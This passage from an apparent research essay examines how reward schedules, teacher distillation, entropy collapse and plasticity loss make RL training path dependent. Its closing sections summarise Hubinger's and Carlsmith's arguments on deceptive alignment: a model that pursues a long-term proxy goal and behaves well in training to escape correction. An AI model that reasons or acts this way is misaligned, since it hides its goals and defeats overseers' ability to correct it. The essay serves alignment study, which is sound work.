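| Starting model | Before RL | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the answer | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.9% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
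| Fine-tuned to avoid the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Clay and colleagues take the middle row as evidence that dense reward can teach behaviour that the base model almost never produces. The gain is large, but a model that is right 3.9% of the time would almost certainly be right at least once in 128 attempts, so by the sceptics' measure it could already solve the problem. The bottom row is a stricter test, and dense reward failed it. The model's average reward rose to about 0.6, so it relearned some of the intermediate steps, but it never gave the right answer. Training and testing on one problem also leaves open whether the model learned a method or only the solution to that problem.

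These experiments suggest that a sparse reward mostly selects among complete answers the model already produces. A dense reward can also select among partial answers, and repeated selection can build a complete answer that the model almost never produced at first. This process depends on the model producing each part and on partial credit leading all the way to the complete answer. It can stall partway, as it did with PREPEND and with the model that Clay and colleagues had trained to avoid the answer.

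### Adding details later

Some schedules delay a reward because it would interfere with learning the main task, as the penalties for effort did with walking robots. DeepSeek reports that in the last stage of R1's reinforcement learning, it used rewards from a model of human preferences for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching R1 to exploit flaws in the preference model. Moonshot AI reports training Kimi k1.5 without a penalty for long answers at first and then adding a constant one, because an early penalty could slow learning. These are the developers' reasons for their designs, which are weaker evidence than a matched comparison.

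*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of how an extra reward can go wrong. The researchers wanted a 4-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in the language of the question, but the released model often reasoned in English. Fine-tuning on worked solutions in six languages corrected this, but then about a fifth of the model's non-English answers never finished, mostly because it repeated itself.

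Reinforcement learning stopped the repetition. When Li and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, however, the model went back to English, and just 8.7% of its non-English answers were in the requested language. So they added a language reward and trained in two phases:

$$R_{\text{add}} = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell \qquad\text{then}\qquad R_{\text{gate}} = C\,(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$$

C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ℓ measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the reasoning is in the requested language. A wrong answer with reasoning entirely in that language receives a reward of 0.3 in the first phase and 0 in the second.

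The difference can be large for a model that rarely solves the problem. If it is correct 10% of the time, switching completely to the requested language raises its average reward by 0.3 under the first formula. Raising its success rate from 10% to 50% would add only 0.28 and is much harder. Under the second formula, the language switch adds 0.03 until the model solves more problems.

During the first, additive phase, 63.1% of all positive reward went to wrong answers. Making the language reward conditional on success in the second phase cut this to zero. Late in the second phase, 43.8% of training answers were both correct and in the right language, compared with 20.5% late in the first. On the test problems, however, the share that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts, in the right language and without running on, fell from 84.6% before reinforcement learning to 83.4% after the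 first phase and 81.7% after the second. Because one success is enough, this measure could miss a gain in reliability.

The change may have mattered so little on the test because the fine-tuned model already answered in the right language about 99% of the time, so nearly every answer, right or wrong, received most of the 0.3 bonus. A bonus that every answer receives cancels out when the learner compares answers. The second formula then mainly widened the reward gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.7 to 1. A model that still tended to reason in English would probably have been more vulnerable to the first formula.

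The experiment shows that a language reward is needed to keep the model from returning to English. It doesn't show that two phases are better than one, because Li and colleagues never used the conditional reward from the start. The second phase also had a lower limit on answer length and larger batches, and each run used one seed. Zhu and colleagues built a similar condition into their travel reward from the first step, by giving no reward for a plan in the wrong format.

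### Withdrawing a teacher

A stronger or better-trained model can also provide the early guidance. In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer and the teacher rates every token in it. The rating acts as an advantage:

$$d_t = \ln \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

If the teacher assigns a token probability 0.6 and the student assigns it 0.3, then d is 0.69 and the update makes the token more likely. This signal is available even when every answer in a group fails. But it rewards matching the teacher whether or not that leads to success, so it can hold back a student that could do better than its teacher.

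Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guide, Then Let Go*, tested this with teachers smaller than their students. They first trained each teacher on the task, then gave its signal a weight of

$$\lambda = \max\left(1 - \frac{M_{\text{student}}}{M_{\text{teacher}}},\; 0\right)$$

where M is the recent average success rate in training. If the teacher succeeds 60% of the time and the student 15%, the weight is 0.75. Once the student catches up, the teacher is gone for good and the student trains on the task reward alone.

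The tests covered household tasks, online shopping and science experiments, all simulated in text, and every student was trained for 150 updates. With a 1.5B teacher and a 7B student, changing the teacher's weight during training gave an average success rate of 64.8%. Training on reward alone gave 53.0%, and keeping the teacher's weight constant gave 39.1%, slightly below the teacher's own 40.9%. The ranking was the same with a larger student and a better teacher, though the advantage over reward alone shrank to 4.4 points with a 14B student.

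Fading the teacher on a fixed schedule worked almost as well as the adaptive rule when the schedule was the right length. In a separate comparison on three of the five tests, the adaptive rule averaged 69.7%, and a linear fade over 20 updates averaged 68.3%. Fades over 40, 60 and 80 updates averaged 59.6%, 63.3% and 63.5%. The dip at 40 has no obvious explanation and may be chance. Huang and colleagues tested each finished model three times, but this doesn't measure how much the results would change if they repeated the training. The adaptive rule's main advantage may be that nobody has to search for the right schedule.

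*Sequential Beats Joint* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that an abrupt switch can work better than a gradual one. A student model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from an 8-billion-parameter teacher for 60 steps, then from the task reward alone. It averaged 80.6% on three kinds of logic puzzle, compared with 68.9% when the teacher's signal was faded gradually and at most 62.8% when the two signals were combined throughout. The results were much closer on mathematics, where the two-stage method scored 31.8%, statistically tied with the three strongest alternatives, including the teacher's signal alone at 31.0%.

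The gradual schedule in that study differed from the abrupt one in more than smoothness. It started the teacher's weight at 0.2 and included the task reward from the start, so the student never learned from the teacher alone. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the worst schedule was an abrupt switch that kept a small teacher at full weight for 80 updates, by which time the student no longer needed it. An abrupt switch seems to work if the teacher is still worth imitating until it is removed.

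In Li, Chen and colleagues' account, the teacher stage widens what the student can do and the reward stage selects from it. On the logic puzzles, the untrained student solved 33.0% of problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training on the task reward alone raised this to 68.1%, and learning from the teacher alone raised it to 94.9%. But after learning from the teacher, the student was right on only 53.9% of single attempts. The reward stage raised that to 80.6%, mostly by making the student choose more reliably among solutions the teacher also favoured.

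The adaptive teacher also bears on path dependence. In the 1.5B-to-7B experiment, the teacher's guidance ended after 52 updates on the household tasks and after 29 on the other two. The student then trained for about 100 more updates in the same way as a student that had never had a teacher. It still finished ahead of that student by 21 points on familiar household tasks, 15 on shopping and 10 on familiar science tasks. Nobody has continued the training to see whether the other student would catch up.

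## By what mechanisms could an early stage leave a lasting mark?

Students that had briefly learned from a teacher were still ahead about 100 updates after the teacher was removed. An early stage can have a lasting effect like this by changing what the learner tries, and therefore what data it later learns from. It can also change the network so that it learns less from any later data. Some features of ordinary training erase the effects of an early stage.

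### Actions that become too rare to try

A reinforcement learner gathers its own data, so if early training has made an action rare, the learner seldom finds out when that action has become the better choice.

The smallest example is a single decision between two actions, where the better one pays Δ more than the other. The policy keeps a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the score. Let p be the probability of the better action, and suppose the learner follows the exact gradient, without sampling noise. As Mei and Osband (2026) show in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, each score then changes at a rate equal to the action's probability times its advantage. The better action's advantage is Δ(1−p) and the other's is −Δp, so one score rises at the rate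 Δp(1−p) while the other falls at the same rate. Turning the scores back into probabilities multiplies the change by p(1−p) once more, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

When p is small, halving it makes recovery four times slower. The time needed to climb from p₀ back to 1/2 is

$$T = \frac{1}{2\Delta}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

One unit of time is 1/(learning rate) updates, so with a learning rate of 0.01 it is 100 updates. The last column of the table applies to learners that sample, and shows the share of groups of 16 attempts that include the better action at least once.

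| Starting probability | Time to reach 1/2 (Δ = 1) | Groups with the better action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6.6 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 54 | 15% |
| 0.001 | 506 | 1.6% |

Now suppose an early bonus makes the worse action look better by 10. It pushes p from 1/2 down to 0.01 in 5.4 units. Once the designer removes the bonus, the true gap of 1 takes 54 units to bring p back to 1/2. Recovery is slow only because the later reward is weaker than the early one. The equation is symmetrical, so an opposing gap of 10 would bring p back in 5.4 units. If the bonus had made the worse action look better by just 1, p would have fallen only to about 0.12 in 5.4 units, and recovery would have taken another 5.4.

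Sampling makes the problem worse. At p = 0.001, more than 98% of groups contain only the worse action, so the learner learns nothing from them and waits an average of 63 groups to see the better action once. Tasks with many steps are harder still, because the learner has to take several rare actions in a row. This is why the agent in the two-door corridor almost never reached the left door once it stepped right 99% of the time.

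With three actions, even exact gradients can move a policy toward a suboptimal action for a while. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) compares two starting policies for actions with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. Both choose the worst action 94% of the time. One chooses the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and it is close to the best policy after 100 updates. The other has those two probabilities swapped and needs more than 7,000 updates. Their average rewards at the start are 0.153 and 0.149, so it would hardly have been possible to distinguish them by performance.

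In the slow case, the second-best action starts out more common than the best one, so its score grows faster and it comes to dominate the policy. The worst action then helps to keep it dominant, because as long as the policy sometimes picks the worst action, the average reward stays below 0.9 and the second-best action has a positive advantage. Because the policy picks the second-best action most often, its score can rise faster than the best action's. Mei and Osband call this self-trapping. It can't happen with two actions, because the worse one always has a negative advantage. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (2021) constructs longer tasks in which the best action's score keeps falling through a long first stage.

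*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) proves that a method that learns from sampled actions is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if it reacts slowly to drawing the same poor action repeatedly. A method that reacts too fast can commit to that action after an unlucky run. The plain softmax update reacts slowly enough to avoid this, which partly explains its slow recovery.

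*Completion vs Optimality* (2026) attributes this kind of commitment to the first update. Its agents plan their effort over a simulated career, and six to eight of every ten seeds settled into the same inferior policy whether training covered 13 years of the career or 49. This is evidence that longer careers don't help, but showing that the first update determines the outcome would require changing only that update.

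Anything that makes the learner try the rare action again would undo this mechanism. In the two-door corridor, the designer could start some episodes in cell 1, next to the left door. An agent that steps left 1% of the time would reach that door in about 1% of those episodes, up from one in ten billion. Mei and Osband instead change the update to shrink the contribution of actions that are both rare and bad. This removes most of the self-trapping, and their learner escaped from the 7,000-update start much sooner. Their proof covers policies that store each score separately. They give a counterexample with shared parameters, although a small neural network that classified handwritten digits still recovered faster with their method.

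Another common remedy is an *entropy bonus*, extra reward for spreading choices widely. With weight τ, it changes the gap that drives the two-action policy from Δ to

$$\Delta + \tau \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

At p = 0.001 and τ = 0.1, a gap of 1 becomes 1.69. That helps, but p² still multiplies the gap, so recovery remains slow. It is much easier to keep p from falling that far.

### Does a larger early reward leave a deeper mark?

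In the plain two-action example it does. GRPO, however, cancels the overall scale of the reward when it divides by the group's spread. If it could measure that spread exactly, Δ would drop out of the equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$$

An early bonus would then take 9.8 units of training time to push p from 1/2 to 0.01, whether it made the worse action look better by 1 or by 100. After the bonus was removed, p would recover in another 9.8 units. In practice, GRPO samples small groups of attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation can help only when the better action appears in a group. If it appears once among 16 attempts, its advantage is 3.9, compared with 0.94 without the division.

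Relative weights still matter. If the better of two actions earns a reward of 1 and the worse earns 0, a bonus of 0.5 on the worse action leaves the better one ahead, and GRPO makes the same update as it would without the bonus. A bonus of 2 reverses the ranking, and a bonus of 20 has the same effect as a bonus of 2. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a similar cancellation in training on video, where a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct answer by a common factor has no effect.

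The same division by the spread can make a tiny reward do lasting damage. Wang's household agents collapsed under every shaping weight from 0.01 to 0.1. In one attempt to rescue them, Wang faded the shaping reward slowly to zero, but performance had already turned down by about step 57. The agent did not recover, even though roughly the last 30 steps of training used almost nothing but the task reward. In another attempt, Wang stopped dividing by the spread 70 steps after the collapse, and the agent scored zero in 11 successive tests. But an agent whose shaping reward faded out quickly, while performance was still improving, finished with a success rate of 40.1%, against 49.5% for a comparable agent that never had the shaping reward.

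The collapsed agents failed every attempt, so the task reward gave training nothing to reinforce. As the two-action example suggests, this is probably why they stayed collapsed. Most of these runs used one seed, and 30 steps is a short time to wait for a recovery. Still, the fast and slow fades differed only in when the same extra reward ended. The most reliable fix was never dividing by the spread, and the agent trained that way ended at 51.6% with the shaping reward still in place. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026) lists other cases in which the division amplified a small extra reward, including one where a penalty on the length of wrong answers collapsed training.

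The optimiser can also cancel the reward's scale. Adam, the usual optimiser for large networks, divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so multiplying every reward by ten from the start leaves the steps almost unchanged. Ending a large bonus partway through training does change them, because the running average still includes the earlier, larger gradients. If the gradients shrink tenfold when the bonus ends, the next steps are about ten times too small. With a common setting, in which the average of squared gradients keeps 99.9% of its value at each update, the steps take about 4,600 updates to return to about 70% of their proper size. At 95%, they take about 90. A large early reward can therefore slow the later stage through the optimiser alone, and resetting the optimiser at the switch prevents this.

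*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) tested directly for *hysteresis*, meaning that undoing a change takes a stronger push than preventing it would have. They rewarded a policy's samples for agreeing with one another, which drives the policy towards a single answer. To oppose this, they moved a little probability from each of 64 actions to its neighbours after every update. One run began with probability spread broadly across the actions, and another with 99% on one action.

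With plain steps along the expected gradient, a leak of 0.024 kept a policy that started broad from collapsing, but a policy that started collapsed needed 0.038 to spread out again. Between those two values, the same training gave different results depending on the start. The ratio of the two thresholds was about 1.6, and it was still 1.40 when Hwang and Hwang sampled the rewards in groups of 16, so sampling noise did not remove the effect. With group normalisation added, the policy collapsed even at a leak of 0.5. When they then replaced plain steps with Adam, the thresholds were 0.01378 and 0.01381, and the start no longer affected the result.

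The Adam test is too limited to show that Adam removes path dependence. It was one small test without a neural network, and it measured how much exploration a policy needs rather than the effect of a changing reward. In the same study, networks trained with AdamW, a close variant, still ended up in different places depending on where they began.

Their more informative test used a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. It answered ten-option questions with a single letter and was rewarded for matching the majority of its own answers, with a bonus for rare letters. When the bonus was added after GRPO's division, with a weight of 0.97, a model that began with varied answers kept its most common letter at about 50%, while one that began collapsed stayed collapsed. Raising the weight to 2.4 reversed the collapse within 40 steps. When the bonus was added before the division, a weight of only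 0.30 brought both models to the same state, with the most common letter at about 80%. Whether the starting point mattered therefore depended on an implementation detail, the placement of the bonus.

In the collapsed model, the probability of giving any letter but the favourite was only about two in 100 million for the median question. For most questions the model never produced a second letter, so training must have made other letters more likely through parameters shared with other questions. The two-action example leaves out this effect. In a real network, training in one situation can revive an action that the policy has stopped trying in another.

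### Falling entropy

Policy entropy measures how widely a policy spreads its choices:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln \pi(a)$$

A policy's entropy is 0.69 nats for an even choice between two actions and 0.056 nats for a 99-to-1 choice. *What Broke & Why* explains why reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy. Rewarding successful attempts concentrates probability on them, so the model explores less and finds fewer new successes. Training then reinforces a narrower set of behaviours, which lowers entropy further. An early reward can start this loop on behaviour that a later reward doesn't favour.

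In long tasks, a small drop in exploration at each step can matter a great deal. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents that make more than 75 tool calls, notes that one early choice can determine the whole search that follows. Suppose an agent takes its most likely option 95% of the time at each of 75 steps. It will choose a different option at least once in about 98% of attempts. If it takes its most likely option 99% of the time, that share falls to about 53%.

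Low entropy is not a problem if the policy has found the right answer, so *Long-MDR* treats a fall in entropy as collapse only if the reward has also stopped rising. It then returns to an earlier point in the run and resumes training from there with added pressure to explore. Applying that pressure from the start could interfere with learning from new successes, and the model already explores a lot at that stage.

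Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can also reduce entropy. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a coding model with 3 billion parameters for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the same examples, then trained every version with the same 400 steps of GRPO. Before GRPO, longer fine-tuning raised the share of problems solved on one attempt from 15.1% to 18.7% and cut entropy from 0.227 to 0.120. The order reversed during GRPO, when the share solved at least once in ten attempts peaked at 80.6% for the version with the least fine-tuning and at 48.1% for the one with the most.

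They attribute this to GRPO running out of groups with differing rewards, which it needs to learn. With eight attempts per group, more than half of all groups have identical rewards once the success rate falls below 8.3%. The most heavily fine-tuned version's success rate dropped to 2% by step 200. A different model, with 6.7 billion parameters, started with success rates above 35%, and its versions finished close together even though longer fine-tuning had more than halved its entropy. So low entropy seems to do harm mainly when success is also rare.

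The size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate test after training, with 128 attempts at each problem instead of 20, the least fine-tuned version scored 59.7% and the most fine-tuned scored 55.3%, a much smaller gap. All the tests used the same 40 problems. Neither a penalty for drifting from the starting model nor a softer fine-tuning target fixed the worst version.

Other attempts to keep or restore entropy have had mixed results. GRPO normally *clips* its updates, which limits the proportion by which any word's probability can change in one round. With a limit of 20%, a word at 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but a word at 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) found that raising the upper limit slowed the fall in entropy and sometimes reversed it. Entropy collapsed quickly when the model trained only on successful answers and stayed high when it trained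 only on failures. Sampling at a higher *temperature*, which makes the model's choices more random, did not prevent collapse in *SCOPE-RL* (2025). *Internalize the Temperature* (2026) had more success by training a collapsed model to adopt a more spread-out version of its own policy. With further training, that model earned more reward than one that had continued without this step.

A collapsed policy can regain variety in its actions and still leave out the one the task requires. After Wang's agents collapsed, their entropy rose again, but they still completed no tasks.

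### When the network itself learns less

The problems described so far are in the data. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found cases where the network couldn't learn from good data. They named this the *primacy bias*, after the human tendency to give too much weight to first impressions.

In their *heavy priming* experiment, Nikishin and colleagues had a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps before starting normal training. After almost a million further steps, the agent still had not recovered. This setup is unrealistic, but an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also performed poorly throughout. A fresh network with the same settings learned quickly from that agent's stored experience, which shows that the failing agent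 had collected good enough data.

To fix this, they reset some or all of the network's layers at intervals and kept the replay buffer. The table gives the average score after dropping the top and bottom quarters of results. Each agent is a standard method, and each score uses the best settings they found for it.

| Agent and tasks | No resets | Resets |
|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
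| SAC, simulated robots, direct measurements | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots, camera images | 569 | 762 |

The 95% intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets helped most when the agent made many updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. Resetting the optimiser along with the layers made almost no difference because its running averages adjusted quickly, so in these agents, at least, the lasting effect of early training was in the weights.

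Freitag and colleagues found the opposite in their two-stage robot training, where resetting the networks at the switch did great harm. The results probably differ because of what the agents had learned in the early stage. Freitag and colleagues' agents had learned the task, and a fresh network had to learn it again under penalties that discouraged trying. Nikishin and colleagues' agents had fitted a small amount of early experience too closely, and their reward stayed the same after the reset. Resets are also a problem for language models because GRPO normally keeps no store of old attempts from which a reset model could relearn. Nikishin and colleagues mention earlier work by Igl and colleagues that avoids this problem by training a fresh network to imitate the old one.

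Researchers have since come to treat the primacy bias as part of a wider problem, *plasticity loss*. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define it as the final error of a network with some training history minus that of a freshly initialised network, after both have had the same training on a new task. A positive result means that the earlier training has made the network worse at learning.

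The survey describes several symptoms. Some units become *dormant*, meaning their average activity is a tiny fraction of their layer's average. Weights grow, which can push units into a range where they barely respond to changes in their input. The network's features can also lose *rank*, meaning they vary in fewer independent directions. Later layers then receive similar inputs for different situations and have trouble assigning them different values. These symptoms are more likely when the training data changes, and a reinforcement learner changes its own data with every update.

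It is less clear which of these are causes. Klein and colleagues say that dormant units may be only a symptom, and that the link between rank and performance depends on the learning rate and other choices. Plasticity loss also appears without many updates per step, so they doubt that frequent updates are the root cause and think they amplify the loss instead.

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, looked for the effect in language models with 5 million to 314 million parameters. Each model trained on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, over and over. At intervals they trained a copy on Vietnamese, which was never part of the cycle, and measured how fast its errors fell. At first, experience with other languages helped most of the models. Eventually every model got slower at learning Vietnamese.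 They estimated the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline began as

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

where P is the number of parameters, leaving out the table that represents the vocabulary. For a billion parameters this comes to about 1.8 trillion tokens. That agrees fairly well with a result they cite from Springer and colleagues, whose billion-parameter models became worse at fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion. But the formula rests on eight much smaller models, and the changes in learning speed were mostly a percent or two.

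Three of the smaller models also declined when all eight languages were mixed together from the start, so the decline doesn't require a change of task. None of the usual symptoms explained the pattern. In the model with 106 million parameters, weights shrank for many cycles after learning had begun to get worse. This suggests that the length of an early stage in a reward schedule could matter regardless of what the stage teaches. But a few hundred updates of reinforcement learning are a tiny amount of training by comparison.

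Fine-tuning may do this kind of damage sooner. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) describes over-trained models whose gradients are large but produce little useful change in the parameters. It proposes undoing part of the previous stage by averaging the model with its base model and resetting the neurons most responsible for its extreme outputs.

### Warm starts and ossification

In 2020 Ash and Adams trained image classifiers on part of a dataset and then on all of it. These "warm-started" networks fitted the training images as well as networks trained on the full dataset from the start, but they did worse on new images. Ash and Adams's remedy, *shrink and perturb*, scales down all the weights and adds a little noise before the second stage, which keeps some of the early learning but weakens its influence.

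This is a clean case of path dependence because both networks finish on the same data and fit it equally well. Klein and colleagues have since reported similar findings, in which damage from a small first dataset persisted after the network had seen the complete one but would not have been visible in training performance.

In 2021 Danny Hernandez and colleagues found a related effect in language models that trained first on ordinary text and then on Python code. Pretraining helped a lot when there was little code to learn from. But with a lot of code, small pretrained models did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch, an effect the researchers called *ossification*. It is easy to overlook because pretraining still helps when the second stage is short.

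### What erases an early stage

The best-known effect that works against a lasting mark is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses what it knew when it learns something new. The new task often needs the same parameters that held the old skill, and training can overwrite them if it doesn't also exercise that skill. Extinction in Tong and colleagues' simulated students is a version of this, since a run of failures at step six undid their learning of the previous five steps. The usual way to prevent forgetting is to mix some of the old task into the later stage.

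Training doesn't make a model forget everything equally. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on some problems can make a language model unable to solve others. The model learns from its own attempts, so training improves its performance on problems it could already solve and worsens it on the rest. In that case, forgetting increases an early advantage instead of erasing it.

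*Weight decay*, a small shrinkage of every parameter at each update, slowly removes whatever current training doesn't maintain. Its strength depends on the learning rate. In Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' largest model, an unused weight would lose about 60% of its value over the 9,537 updates for one language. At the much lower learning rate that Aphale and Liu used for GRPO, 400 updates with the same decay setting would remove about 0.004%. Weight decay can therefore erase much of the effect of earlier training in pretraining, but almost none of it in a short run of reinforcement learning.

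Networks can also reorganise late in training. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues followed a small network as it learned to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock. It first memorised the examples. It then built a general method for addition while its score on the training examples hardly changed, and finally lost the memorised answers. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, was important because the general method needed smaller weights for the same results. An early solution can therefore disappear long after it seems settled, if something in training favours its replacement.

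Finally, some training ends at the same policy wherever it starts. Given enough time, the two-action policy with exact gradients reaches the better action from any start. With an entropy bonus of weight 0.1 and a gap of 1, every start leads to p = 0.99995. Hwang and Hwang proved a similar result for a policy that chooses among ten possible answers and earns reward only for agreeing with itself, with a pull towards choosing evenly. When the pull's strength is above 0.28, every start ends in an even spread. Below 0.1, the answer that starts ahead almost always wins. Between those values, the outcome depends on how far ahead that answer was at the start.

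These forces can erase some effects of an early stage and leave others. A network can forget the behaviour it learned in that stage and still keep the dormant units and large weights that developed during it. It would then act like a network without that history but learn its next task more slowly.

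## What evidence would show that early stages decide the outcome?

Training can preserve or erase the effects of an early stage, and theory rarely predicts which will happen in a particular run. An experiment could show this, but "path dependence" covers several claims, and people often take evidence for one as evidence for another.

### Several claims under one name

In *Path Dependence in ML Inductive Biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger break path dependence into eight questions and guess that the answers are correlated. Seven of the questions are simple to test on agents in the two-door corridor, where the left door gives a reward of 2 and the right door gives a reward of 1.

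| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| Runs vary with the seed | Train 20 agents that differ only in seed and count how many choose each door |
| Small changes matter | Train 20 more with a slightly different learning rate and count again |
| Outcomes form distinct clusters | See whether each agent nearly always uses one door, or whether agents fall anywhere in between |
| Clusters are stable | Nudge a right-going agent's parameters towards going left, resume training and see whether it returns |
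| The middle of training predicts the end | Compare each agent's door halfway through with its door at the end |
| Early interventions work | Add a bonus for steps right at the very start and compare the final choices |
| Circuits survive | Find the units that produce the choice early on and see whether the same ones produce it at the end |

A *circuit* is a group of connected units that together perform one part of a network's computation. The remaining question is whether comparing two finished solutions, for example by size, could predict which one training will reach, without following training step by step.

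One of these claims can easily be true without the other. With the task reward alone, nearly every agent in the corridor learns to use the left door, so the 20 seeds give the same result. But a large enough early bonus for steps to the right will make all 20 agents learn to use the right door and keep using it. Comparing seeds would show no path dependence in this training, even though an early intervention changes the outcome.

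Two commenters on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay disagreed about path dependence. One would have bet that most current networks have basically none, because training runs replicate so well. The other replied that a simple push could produce an outcome that only one random start in 10<sup>15</sup> would reach by itself. To illustrate, this commenter trained a toy network with a penalty on its weights for about 100 steps and then removed the penalty. The network kept an unusual solution for at least 5,000 steps. The first commenter accepted that such pushes probably exist but wouldn't call the result path dependence, since the path hardly matters in runs that nobody pushes. The broader usage, which includes the effects of pushes, is more helpful for reward schedules because a schedule is a deliberate push.

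Runs can also differ when order has no influence. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Joe Carlsmith on whether AIs might fake good behaviour during training, describes work by Chris Mingard and colleagues, who found that training sometimes behaves much like drawing random networks until one fits the data. Two such draws could behave very differently on new inputs, even though no early stage had constrained a later one. Carlsmith therefore objects to grouping all these properties together. Variation between seeds shows that the random start matters, but an effect of task order on the final model would be better evidence that training has to build a model piece by piece.

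Hebbar and Hubinger ask whether consistency over time goes with consistency between runs. Suppose that halfway through training, ten of the 20 agents go left and ten go right. If every agent keeps to its door, its choice at halfway perfectly predicts its final choice, but one run is a poor predictor of another. If the right-going agents all switch later, all the runs end the same way, but the halfway check gives the wrong prediction for ten of them. If all 20 agents go left at halfway and continue to do so, both kinds of consistency hold. Hubinger allowed for this last case in a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, though the talk mostly treats high and low path dependence as opposites.

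### What depends on the answer

A developer may be able to check some property of a model, such as which goal it pursues, only while the model is fairly simple. The result still holds for the finished model if early properties persist, but it may not if new circuits replace the old ones late in training. Hebbar and Hubinger describe a case where a property looks stable for most of training and then disappears because a late circuit displaces the ones that produced it. In that case, getting the same good result from several early checks would give the developer false confidence.

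Whether two laboratories with similar training recipes get similar models depends on how consistent training is between runs. If small changes to the recipe matter, one laboratory's well-behaved model is weak evidence about another's, and the second laboratory may have to copy the recipe very closely. Hebbar and Hubinger suggest that if the changes that spoil a model's goals also spoil its abilities, the second laboratory would at least notice that something had gone wrong.

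Hubinger's talk applies the distinction to *deceptive alignment*. A deceptively aligned model has different goals from its trainers, but it behaves well in training because it expects to achieve more of those goals later if training leaves it unchanged. A model that shares its trainers' goals would behave the same way during training, so Hubinger asks which kind training is more likely to produce.

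If path dependence is high, the outcome depends on what the model learns first. Early in training it picks up rough substitutes for the intended goal, as the CoinRun agent did when it learned to run right. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training. If its goal is still a rough substitute by then, it could increase its reward by using what it has learned about what its trainers want. Training could correct the goal, or make the model aim at whatever its trainers want, but Hubinger thinks both take many small improvements. Making the substitute goal long-term looks quicker. A model whose goal is to run right for years to come has a reason to do whatever training rewards now. From then on its goal makes no difference to its reward, so training stops correcting the goal.

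A model that had the right goal before it understood its training would gain nothing from deception and would keep that goal. Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to learn a complex goal that early, because improving a substitute goal that already works fairly well brings smaller and smaller gains.

If path dependence is low, the order in which a model learns things doesn't matter, so Hubinger compares the finished models. Deceptive models are simpler to specify because almost any long-term goal is enough. They are also slower because they have to reason from their own goal to what training rewards. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but thought both cases possible. Correcting a model's goal early is promising if path dependence is high but may be wasted effort if it is low.

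Carlsmith doubts that training would find the quick route. Training changes a model in small steps, guided by whether each one raises the reward, and caring about coins over a slightly longer period may bring none of the benefit of caring about them forever. Carlsmith also notes that the argument assumes the order of early stages has a lasting influence. If training favours fast models strongly enough, it might produce a deceptive model and then turn it into one that simply seeks reward. Carlsmith guesses that the path does matter, and that deception is more likely if it does.

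Another commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's essay objected to describing high and low path-dependence "worlds", because some training processes are probably very path dependent and others hardly at all. They saw path dependence as a property of each process, and suggested that developers could choose a process partly on that basis. This seems right, and it means that a result from one training process may not hold for others. The same commenter pointed out that low path dependence is harder to prove, because it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. A further comment predicted that the path dependence most relevant to safety would come from models influencing their own training data, as they do in reinforcement learning but not in ordinary pretraining.

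### Swapping the stages

To test a coarse-to-fine schedule, take a simulated robot that should walk fast without jerky movements or wasted effort. The rough stage rewards speed alone. The fine stage also subtracts penalties for jerks and effort, so its reward is the task reward. Each stage lasts N updates. The experimenter trains four groups of robots:

- rough, then fine
- fine, then rough
- mixed, with N updates on each reward in random order
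- fine only, for 2N updates

Every robot then trains on the task reward for another K updates. This is the common final stage.

The fine-only group is needed because a rough stage might help whether it comes first or second. Freitag and colleagues showed that agents benefit from a rough stage, but they never placed it second. If robots do equally well with the rough stage in either position, and better than the fine-only group, then they benefit from the stage regardless of the order.

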